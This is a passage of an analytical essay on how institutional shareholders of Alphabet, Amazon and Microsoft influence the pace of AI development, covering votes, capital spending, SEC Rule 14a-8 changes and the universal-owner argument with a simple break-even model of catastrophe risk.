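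The people with the most influence over Alphabet's AI strategy did far better. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, won about 96% of the outside vote, Brin 94% and Page 93%. Outsiders had been willing to oppose a founder in 2025, when 19% of all votes went against Page, probably more than half of the outside vote. In 2026 only 2% of all votes did. Alphabet's capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as data centres, had meanwhile risen by 74% in a year to $91.4 billion. The founders could have re-elected everyone by themselves, so the outsiders' votes didn't affect the result. But the directors had no reason to read those votes as a protest against the pace of AI development.

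### Buying and keeping the shares

When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin wrote that they were creating a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons." Anyone who has bought shares since then could have known that outsiders would not control the company. An investor who chose Alphabet anyway accepted a share of the profits without much say in how the company earned them. This weakens the excuse of powerlessness for all investors except index funds, because they could have bought something else and can still sell.

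This does not make buying existing shares a serious wrong, because none of the money goes to Alphabet, and selling them usually just passes them to someone else. But an investor who claims to practise stewardship and can choose between the two traded classes has little reason to hold only Class C, because its holders give up even the right to protest at the annual meeting.

Buying new shares is different because the money goes directly to the company. On 3 June 2026, two days before the meeting, Alphabet (2026) announced the pricing of an $84.75 billion equity raise to "Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute". That was almost as much as the company's total capital spending in 2025. An institution that bought shares in the sale and then voted for the data proposal would have done much more to speed up Alphabet's AI work than to restrain it.

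Not all of the money necessarily went into the race, because data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. Alphabet also generated $165 billion in cash from its operations in 2025, so it could have paid for much of the expansion without selling shares. Even so, buyers who knew of the warnings about AI contributed more directly than people who kept shares they already owned.

### How two pension funds changed the board

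In October 2025 Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee. Court papers show that the committee resulted from a lawsuit about competition law, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal on AI oversight prompted it. Hennessy's letter to shareholders presented the committee as a sign of the board's commitment to oversight, and the board cited it when opposing that proposal.

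In December 2021 two public pension funds sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), blaming them for anticompetitive practices at Google. One fund serves police officers and firefighters in Detroit, and the other serves county employees in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The directors denied wrongdoing but agreed to settle. Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) requires the board to create the committee and the company to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years.

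The timing supports this account. On 1 July, Alphabet's lawyers told the court in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that this change was not yet in place and that the settlement would require it. *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a judge gave final approval on 30 September. The committee followed in October, so the settlement let two funds change how the board works even though they could never have outvoted the founders.

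The changes they won may do little for AI safety. The new committee has the same three members as the audit committee, met once in 2025 and deals with AI "as needed". The lawyers could not tell the judge how much of the $500 million Alphabet would have spent anyway. The case also took almost four years and rested on a claim that the directors had failed in their legal duties. Racing to build more capable AI is not illegal in itself, so shareholders would probably find it harder to bring a similar case about the pace of development.

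Large institutional shareholders can reach Alphabet's leadership without a lawsuit. The company says it talks to the major ones throughout the year, including about strategy and risk, and passes their views to the board. They could ask what evidence would make Alphabet delay a model, or whether the directors had ever discussed slowing down. By 2025 the big asset managers knew enough to ask, and any that didn't ask are to blame for their silence. They are less to blame than at Microsoft, where they could have followed the question with a vote they had a chance of winning.

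## Amazon: AI spending, the share price and proposals kept off the ballot

Amazon's outside shareholders, like Microsoft's, could pass a proposal by voting together, because no founder controls the result. But they can vote only on proposals that reach the meeting. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none of them reached it.

Shareholders might also speed up the AI race without voting. Critics often assume that investors bid up the shares of whichever company spends the most on AI, so executives feel they have to keep spending. Amazon is a useful test of this because its shares fell after it repeated in October that it plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026.

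### How a share price reaches managers

Buying existing shares gives Amazon no cash, so a purchase can affect the company only by helping to support its share price. One saver can't noticeably affect the price, but large numbers of investors can, and executives care about it.

The share price matters to Amazon's leaders most directly because the company pays its senior executives mostly in shares, which they receive over several years. In 2021 it gave its chief executive, Andy Jassy, an award worth about $212 million, spread over ten years. That schedule gives him a strong reason to want a high share price in 2031 and little reason to chase a rise this quarter. Engineers receive shares too, so a falling price cuts their pay and makes it easier for a competitor to hire them.

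The share price also affects how cheaply a company can raise money. When Alphabet sold new shares in June 2026, a higher price meant it could raise the same sum by selling fewer. This matters more to Amazon than it used to, because its spending now exceeds the cash its business brings in. It has to cover the gap by drawing on its reserves, borrowing or selling something, and borrowing has become expensive. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt passed 5.3% in October 2026, its highest level since 2002, according to AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

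Amazon was worth about $2.6 trillion at the end of October, so its managers have little reason to fear being replaced after a takeover, which a low share price also invites at most companies. Pressure from the board is more realistic, because directors will start asking the chief executive for an explanation if the shares lag behind competitors' for a year or two.

Amazon's managers have a reason to slow down if the share price falls because investors think the company is wasting money, but a reason to build faster if it falls because Amazon's cloud business is growing more slowly than Microsoft's. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reports that Amazon's cloud growth rates are lower than its peers' and that its high spending makes investors keener to see that it has as much demand as those peers. This is the second kind of pressure,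 and it feeds a race because a competitor's success becomes a reason to spend more.

The investors who move Amazon's share price are mostly not the ones with the most votes. Index funds do not sell Amazon after a bad quarter. New savings flowing into them support its share price, but they also support every other company in the index, whatever it spends on AI. When Amazon's shares jump or fall after its results, other investors' trading is the cause, so these moves are weak evidence of what Vanguard or BlackRock think of the company's strategy.

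### Amazon's results in October 2026

Amazon's capital spending was $128.3 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company planned to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $220 billion, 71% more than in 2025. Most of the money is for AI data centres, but some is for robots, chips and satellites.

Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*. Over the twelve months to September 2026, it was minus $42.4 billion.

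Some of this spending clearly supports the AI race. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, Herrera reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more. In return, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses them. But as at Alphabet, part of Amazon's spending pays for ordinary cloud services.

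On 29 October Amazon repeated the $220 billion figure along with its third-quarter results. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, even though cloud sales had grown by 39.3%, their fastest rate in nearly five years. Investors worried about how much cash Amazon was using, but they also had other reasons to sell: revenue and profit were slightly below forecasts, and both advertising growth and the profit outlook for the holiday season fell short of analysts' expectations. Amazon had announced its spending plan for the year three months earlier, so it was hardly new to investors.

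So far, a falling share price has not made Amazon spend less. Its shares dropped in February after it announced the $200 billion plan, and five months later it added $20 billion to the plan. The latest fall doesn't seem to have worried Jassy, who told investors that the opportunity "remains extraordinary".

### How investors reacted at Alphabet and Microsoft

Economists often measure the effect of news on a share with an event study, which compares the share's return just after an announcement with the return expected from movements in the wider market. Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, their worst day since they began trading, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. By a rough calculation, about 12 percentage points of the drop were therefore specific to Alphabet.

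The calculation does not show which piece of Alphabet's news caused the drop. The company had spent over $51 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, and AP connects the drop to doubts about whether such investments will pay off. But Alphabet had also earned $2.12 a share when analysts expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Missing the profit forecast by nearly 30% would probably have lowered Alphabet's share price whatever it was building.

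Microsoft had also just reported sharply rising AI costs, but its shares fell only 0.2% that day, while Amazon's fell 4.3% in regular trading before its own results came out, according to share price quotes published with StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026).

A year earlier, Alphabet's and Microsoft's fortunes had been reversed. Both reported higher AI spending in late October 2025, and the next day Alphabet's shares rose about 2.5% while Microsoft's fell about 3%. In January 2026, Microsoft's shares fell about 10% in a day after it reported record spending and slightly slower cloud growth.

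These are only a few days' trading, chosen because they were eventful, but the reactions fit better with investors rewarding growth that seems to justify AI spending than with investors rewarding the spending itself. That could still encourage a race, because a company with the most capable model may win customers from the others. The owners who contribute most in this way are the active investors who, unlike index funds, buy a company's shares because it is pulling ahead in AI or sell them because it is falling behind.

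### Doubts about profit and doubts about safety

Investors who sell because AI costs too much may slow the race, but they are not objecting to its dangers. The difference shows in the proposals that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

SOC Investment Group wants Amazon's board to report the return on Amazon's investment in data centres, its own AI models and AI laboratories. The report would include how much future revenue Amazon needs to match its returns of the past ten years. The group calculates that Amazon's capital spending from the start of 2021 to September 2026 came to $559 billion, over four times the total for 2011 to 2020. It adds that Amazon has another $267 billion of commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. It argues that without better disclosure, shareholders are "flying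 blind" when they judge the board.

The supporting statement treats Amazon's position in the race as a financial problem and does not mention safety. It says that in July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its own AI models to concentrate on frontier models, "where competitors have a significant head start". It also attributes the October share fall to capital spending that exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion, but omits the weak advertising sales and profit forecast.

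A report like this might still slow Amazon down. If the revenue needed to justify the spending turned out to be implausibly high, the board would find it harder to approve the next round of data centres. But the directors could also try to recoup the spending sooner by releasing products earlier or cutting research that brings in no revenue, which may include safety research. And an investor who objects only to the poor return will stop objecting once AI becomes very profitable, which is when the companies will have the most reason to race.

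SOC Investment Group has also tried to delay Anthropic's share sale. In October it asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale, and in November it urged investors to be cautious about it. It presents these letters as critiques of the AI laboratories' operations and governance. Because the shares would be new, investors who refused to buy them would deny Anthropic cash.

Other investors want Amazon to pay some of the money to shareholders. At the annual meeting in May 2026, a shareholder asked about a dividend. Jassy replied that the best long-term use of the company's cash was to invest it in AI and other young businesses. A large dividend would leave less for data centres, though few of the people who want one are thinking about AI safety.

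### What Amazon's shareholders voted on in 2026

Four shareholder proposals were on the ballot at the meeting on 20 May 2026. Amazon's board opposed them all, and all four failed. As You Sow, an environmental group, asked how Amazon would meet its climate commitments while building so many data centres for AI. NLPC asked what those commitments were costing, and also pointed to the rising spending on AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, wanted an independent chair, and a group at the conservative Heritage Foundation wanted a report on Amazon's use of outside organisations to vet charities.

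As You Sow's proposal won 18.4% of the vote, down from 20.1% for the same request in 2025. Its representative, Kelly Poole, told the meeting that Amazon's emissions from electricity had risen by nearly 40% between 2022 and 2024. The supporters did not want Amazon to leave the AI race. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) quotes Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, one of the investors behind this year's climate proposals, who wanted "a credible strategy that preserves both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy". Poole wanted the companies to power their data centres without new fossil fuels. Her aim was not to delay data centres, although the need for clean electricity might delay some if the companies agreed.

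Joan Morris, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, made a fifth proposal from the floor of the meeting. She asked the company to set up an advisory council on AI and automation. According to the text from United for Respect (2026), which campaigns for retail and warehouse workers, the council would consist mainly of hourly and frontline workers, alongside worker advocates and independent experts. It would review Amazon's AI and robotics, including the systems that help decide whom the company hires, promotes or dismisses.

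Glass Lewis reports 0.001% support and suggests that investors are reluctant to overrule a board without a clear problem and a sensible solution. The voting procedure is probably a better explanation, because nearly all shareholders vote before the meeting on the company's proxy card, which doesn't normally include floor proposals. Amazon has about 10.7 billion shares, so 0.001% is at most about 107,000 shares, fewer than even a medium-sized pension fund could hold. The result therefore doesn't show that almost all shareholders opposed the council.

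### The seven proposals that never reached a vote

Amazon told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it intended to exclude seven other proposals from the 2026 ballot. Glass Lewis reports that none of them went to a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve. SEC staff agreed with the company about five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. At the same rate, shareholders would have voted on two or three of the seven in 2026.

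One of the proposals kept off the ballot was about AI. The investor network PRI has the text in its database under the title *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, with the status "Omitted". The filers asked whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services match its own responsible AI policy, which promises fairness, privacy and safety, among other things. They pointed to Amazon's part in a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, its work for US immigration authorities, and facial recognition in its Ring doorbells.

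Shareholders who cared about these matters lost a chance to vote on them, and Amazon's board avoided a result that might have embarrassed it. A similar proposal about human rights won more than 26% of the vote at Microsoft in 2025, though neither proposal was about the speed of frontier AI development.

Some investors took their complaint to the director elections instead, opposing both Jonathan Rubinstein and Patricia Stonesifer. Stonesifer sat on the same committee as Rubinstein and had been a director since 1997. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* adds that the committee's members were the three longest-serving independent directors. The third was Jamie Gorelick, the lead independent director. All the company's nominees won a majority.

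### How Rule 14a-8 works

Amazon could leave these proposals out because of how the SEC now handles Rule 14a-8. This federal rule requires companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in the proxy statement and on the proxy card, at the company's expense. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. A shareholder shows that they have held enough stock for long enough. They need $2,000 worth for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year.
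2. They send the company one proposal, of no more than 500 words including the supporting statement, usually at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.
3. The company prints the proposal, persuades the shareholder to withdraw it, or decides to exclude it. To exclude it, the company must send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the proxy statement, with a copy to the shareholder.
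4. If the proposal stays on the ballot, the board usually prints its reasons for opposing it, and shareholders vote.
5. The shareholder may try again in a later year, but the company can refuse if earlier support was too low. The latest vote must have reached 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three times or more.

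If only the votes of 2025 and 2026 count, the 18.4% for Amazon's climate proposal was enough to let it return in 2027. After a third vote it would need 25% to return again, which it has never reached. Morris's proposal for a workers' council received 0.001%, but that result does not count against it, because the limits apply only to proposals that have appeared in the company's own proxy materials.

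A company can also exclude a proposal on any of thirteen grounds. *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, by Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues, summarises them for the SEC on behalf of a group of investors. One covers proposals about the company's ordinary business, and it is probably the biggest obstacle to a proposal about the AI race. Others cover proposals that are misleading, have little to do with the company, duplicate another proposal, or ask for something the company has already largely done. The company must show that one of the grounds applies.

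### The SEC stops reviewing exclusions

From 1947 the SEC's staff informally settled most disputes over whether a company could leave out a shareholder's proposal. The company asked for a no-action letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend action against it for leaving the proposal out. The shareholder could reply before the staff decided. If the staff disagreed with the company, the company usually printed the proposal. Only a court could give a binding answer, but going to court was rarely necessary.

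This system broke down in the autumn of 2025. The staff had not yet answered Microsoft's August request about John Chevedden's proposal when the federal government shut down on 1 October. Microsoft excluded the proposal without their answer, a rare step according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025).

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop answering almost all such requests for the 2026 season, citing the government shutdown and a backlog of other filings. A company could still get a letter saying that the staff did not object if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff did not check whether this was true. They still reviewed claims that a proposal was improper under state law.

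On 14 August 2026 the SEC also stopped sending letters based only on a company's own word that it could exclude a proposal. In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, Keel, May and colleagues at Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, think this second step changes little because those letters were a formality. They warn clients that the risks remain, since companies must still file their reasons and shareholders can sue, as six did in the 2026 season.

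Lewis and colleagues, many of whom file proposals themselves, think the change did more damage. They say companies considered who was likely to sue and found it easier to exclude proposals from small shareholders. Proposals on new subjects such as AI also fared worse, they say, because the staff had never issued guidance on them. But according to the petition, many companies printed proposals they could have excluded, to avoid a lawsuit.

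Glass Lewis's figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fit both accounts. None of the three tried to exclude more proposals than before. Alphabet filed one notice in each of the two years, Meta went from two to none, and Amazon also filed fewer. But unlike before, all of Amazon's notices succeeded, with no outside reviewer to reject the weak ones. Some might also have succeeded under the old system, but shareholders cannot know which.

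### The plan to repeal the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which would leave state law and each company's own rules to determine whether a shareholder proposal appears on the ballot. In its summary, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the agency argues first that the law under which it regulates proxy voting never gave it the power to make such a rule. It also argues that many of the rule's original justifications have proved wrong or matter less today, and that a federal rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own.

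Two related changes would disadvantage shareholders whose proposals are left out. At present, companies face limits on using the proxy cards that shareholders return to vote against a proposal that isn't printed on the card. Under the plan, a company could do so unless the shareholder ticked a box to forbid it. A proposal like Morris's could then have billions of votes cast against it on behalf of people who had never heard of it. The SEC also intends to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, the filings in which investors publish their arguments to other shareholders (SEC, 2026). Investors could still put those arguments on a website, but other shareholders would no longer find them alongside the company's own filings.

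The SEC expects repeal to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 for each proposal. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder activist James McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC puts no dollar value on the benefits of proposals. He cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal is associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what overall market movements would predict. If that is right, a single successful proposal at a company the size of Amazon would be worth hundreds of times the yearly saving. But the study covers governance proposals that passed, and no AI proposal has passed at Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. A report on AI could also be worth having even if it didn't raise the share price.

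A large benefit would not answer the legal objection either. Lewis and colleagues, who anticipated the SEC's plan before it was published, point out that the agency has repeatedly defended its authority over shareholder proposals in rulemakings since 1976. In 2022 it called the process "a cornerstone of engagement" between shareholders and management. The agency could still be wrong about its powers, and the courts may have to decide.

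It is unclear what would replace the rule. Amazon and Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware and Microsoft in Washington, so at least two states' laws would apply. McRitchie warns that boards can often change a company's bylaws without asking shareholders. A board might therefore be able to set the conditions for shareholder proposals that criticise it.

The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC had not taken a final vote by early December. McRitchie expects a vote could come before the 2027 meetings and is asking Congress to press the SEC to withdraw the plan, or at least to apply the current rule to proposals already submitted. That would protect those from SOC Investment Group, which also opposes repeal.

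Microsoft's shareholders have more time because the company has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027, which should cover its next two annual meetings. Holloway reported the agreement a week after the SEC's announcement. It also shows that a company can let shareholders raise a subject without a federal rule, so a board that closes its ballot to their proposals after repeal will have chosen to do so.

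### Who is to blame when there is nothing to vote on

Amazon's shareholders are not to blame for failing to support a proposal they never got to vote on. This excuse matters most for small investors. Someone with $2,000 of Amazon stock cannot get a meeting with the board, and Rule 14a-8 is their only cheap way to put a proposal to all the other shareholders. If the SEC abolishes the rule and Amazon offers nothing in its place, small investors will be able to do very little except vote on directors and executive pay.

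The largest managers have a weaker excuse, because Amazon's directors will talk to BlackRock and Vanguard whether or not a proposal is on the ballot. These managers did not need Rule 14a-8 to ask how Amazon weighs safety against the pressure to keep up with its competitors. The rule gave them questions written by other people each year and made them answer yes or no in public. Without it, they would have to think of the questions themselves. Disclosure rules limit how hard a large shareholder may press a board, but still allow it to ask questions.

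Repeal would therefore put more weight on director elections, which no company can leave off its ballot. Lewis and colleagues predict more votes against directors and pay if shareholders lose the right to file proposals. But a vote against a director carries much less information than a vote for a proposal. Someone who voted against Stonesifer in May could have been objecting to the missing proposals, her 29 years on the board or something else. An investor worried about the AI race would need to tell the board, preferably in public, or the directors could attribute the vote to any of these reasons.

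Voting against a director can also seem unfair if she is good at her job and the investor disagrees with her only about AI, so it makes sense to ask first and vote against her only if the answer is poor. A minority protest vote will not remove her. Large institutions that knew about the dangers by 2025 could have asked, and then voted on the answer, at Amazon in May 2026, when they could also see that the company had kept a responsible AI proposal off the ballot. Those that voted for the whole board without raising the AI race in a meeting or a letter are to blame for that in much the same way as at Microsoft.

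## The universal owner argument applied to an AI portfolio

The largest shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon own shares in all three companies and in most of the rest of the stock market. Lawyers and economists call an investor this diversified a universal owner. If the race between AI developers led to a catastrophe, such an investor would lose far more than the value of its AI shares. According to the universal owner argument, it has a financial reason to restrain any company whose profits endanger the rest of its portfolio. If this argument applies to AI, an institutional investor can't defend its support for the race by saying that its clients' financial interests required it.

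### Where the argument comes from

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) traces the term "universal owner" to the 1990s, when Robert Monks and Nell Minow, who wrote about shareholder power, argued that a pension fund can care about pollution or the retraining of workers, which the owner of a single company would treat as an expense it could not afford. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). A large fund owns a small piece of nearly everything, so its returns depend on the health of the whole economy. Hawley and Williams wanted such funds to take a growing part in making public policy.

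In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, applied the idea to what owners ask of companies. Externalities are costs a company imposes on others without paying for them. For example, an oil company's emissions may contribute to a flood that costs an insurer money. An investor who owns both companies gains from lower emissions if the oil company loses less than the insurer saves. Condon concludes that shareholders may sometimes direct a company away from maximising its own profit. Other scholars call this view portfolio primacy, because it puts the value of the portfolio ahead of the value of any one company.

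Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, reaches a similar conclusion by considering risk. He argues that index funds waste their effort when they try to improve the performance of individual companies, and should instead work on dangers to the whole market, such as climate change, financial instability and social instability. He imagines activist investors who want a very large bank to take more risk for higher returns. An index fund should consider backing the bank's management against them, because the bank's failure could cause losses across the fund's portfolio, as bank failures did in the financial crisis of 2007–09. In a close parallel, an index fund could support a board that wanted to delay an AI model against investors who wanted the company to catch up with a competitor.

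### Why diversification removes only some risks

Suppose a company's share price varies for two reasons. Some of the variation comes from its own products and managers, and some from events that affect every company. If an investor splits its money equally among n companies, and their individual fortunes are independent of each other, the variance of its return is

common variance + (company variance ÷ n)

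If company events give a share's return a standard deviation of 30% and common events add one of 15%, the total standard deviation is about 34%. For a portfolio of 100 companies it is 15.3%, and for 500 companies 15.1%. One firm's failed product hardly affects the large portfolio, because other firms are doing better than expected at the same time. But adding companies cannot bring the figure below 15%, because common events affect every company. Gordon calls this remaining risk systematic risk, though investors who write about stewardship more often call it systemic risk.

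AI poses both company-specific and market-wide risks. If Amazon builds data centres that nobody needs, its shareholders lose money, but an index fund also owns the companies that spent more wisely. If people lost control of an advanced AI system, there might be no unaffected companies to make up the loss.

### When racing pays the owner

A simple model can compare the owner's gain from racing with its expected loss. Suppose racing raises the value of the hyperscalers by a fraction *g* and the value of everything else in the portfolio by *s*, compared with slower development. The hyperscalers make up a fraction *w* of the portfolio. Racing also adds *p* to the probability of a catastrophe, in which the portfolio loses a fraction *L* of its value. On average, racing pays the owner only if

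w·g + (1 − w)·s > p·L

Dividing the left side by *L* gives the break-even probability. The owner should expect to lose money from racing if it raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than this. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Case | w | g | s | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified owner | 20% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Owner of hyperscalers alone | 100% | 5% | – | 100% | 5% |
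| Other holdings gain a little | 20% | 5% | 1% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Other holdings gain as much as hyperscalers | 20% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Catastrophe destroys half the portfolio | 20% | 5% | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| More concentrated index | 35% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 1.75% |

A catastrophe would ruin the diversified owner and the owner of hyperscalers alone equally. But racing earns the diversified owner only 1% on its portfolio, compared with 5% for the other, so the diversified owner should accept only a fifth as much added risk. The founders' holdings are closer to those of the hyperscaler-only owner. Page and Brin could therefore rationally want Alphabet to move faster than Vanguard's clients should, even if they all agreed about the danger.

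The formula treats a 1% chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain loss of 1%. Most savers would much prefer the certain loss, so a cautious owner's break-even point is lower than the table shows.

A more concentrated stock market weakens the argument because it raises *w*, which gives the owner more of the gain. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a publication for large funds, points out that these investors also own the AI build-out through bonds and infrastructure, so share index weights understate how much they have at stake. A fund can lower *w* by buying fewer AI shares. In JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising*, Canada's CPP Investments says it is "knowingly underweight" AI in its US shares because the largest technology companies dominate the market. That protects Canadian pensioners if AI shares fall, but it does not make a catastrophe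 less likely.

### When one company's gain is another's loss

In the first calculation, racing was assumed to make the hyperscalers more valuable as a group. But much of what one company gains may come from its competitors. Suppose an investor has a $100 portfolio with $5 in Amazon, and Amazon raises its value by 10% by racing ahead. The Amazon holding gains 50 cents. If 40 cents of this comes from business that Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies in the portfolio lose, the investor is only 10 cents better off. The investor's break-even probability is then 0.1%, compared with 0.5% if the whole gain were new wealth and 10% for someone who owns only Amazon.

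The answer depends on which competitors lose. If half of the 40 cents came from private laboratories in which the owner had no stake, it would keep 30 cents and break even at 0.3%. The companies' investments in each other also complicate this. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, for example, so a contract that Google loses to Anthropic is only a partial loss for Google's shareholders.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same rivalry in detail. Three laboratories each decide how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. In the main scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.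 When the laboratories race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

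Gan also calculates that a racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083, or roughly 8 percentage points of probability when the total risk is small. The ordinary cost of waiting for money accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to take the prize from the others. Under a common rule, the laboratories should accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

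Gan's model is about laboratories, but an investor with an equal stake in all three would receive a fixed share of their joint payoff, so it should prefer the slower pace. The contrast between racers and owners is sharper in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where a catastrophe would hurt every racer equally. The risk therefore cancels out when each racer decides how soon to deploy, and even an enormous danger doesn't deter them. It would not cancel out for an owner who could slow all the racers at once, because that owner has no reason to care which comes first.

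By the same reasoning, an owner of competing companies also gains if they stop undercutting each other's prices, which hurts customers. Such owners are common. A review on the law site Jotwell of Condon's article puts the chance that two competing companies share a holder with at least 5% of each at more than 90%. Gordon answers that reducing systematic risk protects workers and consumers as well as shareholders. That is a good defence of asking every company for longer safety tests, but not of asking Amazon to stop competing for Microsoft's cloud customers.

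### Gains in the rest of the economy

AI may make banks, hospitals and manufacturers more productive, and a universal owner holds shares in many of them. This is the most serious financial objection to the argument, because in the first calculation *s* applies to four fifths of the portfolio. If racing raised the value of every holding by 5%, a universal owner would accept as much risk as an owner of hyperscalers alone.

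But *s* measures only what the owner gains from having AI sooner. Suppose AI will eventually raise the value of the other holdings by 30%, and slower development would postpone this by a year. At Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, the delay costs the owner about 0.9% of the value of those holdings. That is close to the *s* of 1% in the table, which gives a break-even probability of 1.8%. A delay of 51 months, the difference between Gan's two paths, would cost about 3.6% and raise the break-even probability to 3.9%. In Gan's scenarios the slower path reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, or by 21 in the less dangerous scenario, so the owner would still be much better off waiting. An owner who thinks racing adds only 1 percentage point of risk would conclude that racing is better.

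Racing could also lower the value of other holdings. *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI's Systemic Risks*, an article reposted by Pension Policy International, argues that the rush to build data centres is increasing emissions and taking capital away from clean energy, which will reduce returns across pension portfolios. If this lowered the value of the rest of the portfolio by 1.25%, it would cancel the hyperscalers' 5% gain, and the diversified owner would gain nothing from racing even if a catastrophe were impossible.

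### How likely is a catastrophe?

Nobody can measure *p*, and expert estimates of AI risk are hard to fit into the formula. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, far below the 75% in the main scenario. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five of them, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. They also mentioned race pressures among the causes of the most severe risks.

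These figures are estimates of the total danger, while *p* is only the part that racing adds. If the total were 5% and racing accounted for a fifth of it, *p* would be 1%, the diversified owner's break-even point. A catastrophe can also destroy only part of a portfolio. If it destroyed a tenth, the break-even probability would be 10%.

The argument shows that fairly small probabilities are enough to make racing bad for a diversified owner, but it doesn't prove that racing is bad for every such owner. Each owner needs to form some view of those probabilities. In Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship*, Maria Nazarova-Doyle of the insurer Scottish Widows describes how pension funds get stuck at this point. They believe a systemic risk is important but "can't easily put numbers on the page to prove it".

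Waiting for better numbers has its own dangers. In a March 2025 lecture summarised by ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, Condon criticised DICE, a well-known economic model of climate change. DICE assumes that damage rises with the square of temperature and leaves out tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets, so it severely underestimates the worst outcomes. A financial model of AI could easily have a similar flaw if it extrapolates from the effects of today's products. An owner can avoid relying on a single estimate by working out how high *p* would have to be to change its vote, then asking the companies' boards why they believe *p* is lower than that.

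### The harm a portfolio leaves out

A portfolio can lose at most its whole value. If racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of human extinction, the expected loss of a $1 billion fund rises by $10 million. With about eight billion people alive, the same added risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The fund's calculation doesn't include those deaths, and funds of different sizes would put different values on the same disaster.

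A smaller disaster may hardly appear in the calculation. Someone who loses a job or is injured may own no shares, and a company that replaces workers with AI may become more profitable. Gordon recognises this limit. He writes that a diversified portfolio may include the costs that companies impose on one another, but that the people invested in it also have interests outside it, and that share ownership is very unequal.

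SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes between risks to one company, risks that spread across sectors, and an investment's effects on society and the environment. The universal owner argument shifts investors' attention from company risks to cross-sector risks. It can't account for the social and environmental effects, because an investment may do great harm to people without reducing anyone's returns.

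### The critics of portfolio primacy

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita doubts that index funds will do much about climate change, even though they own nearly every listed company. His paper *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) gives three reasons, and each has a counterpart in AI.

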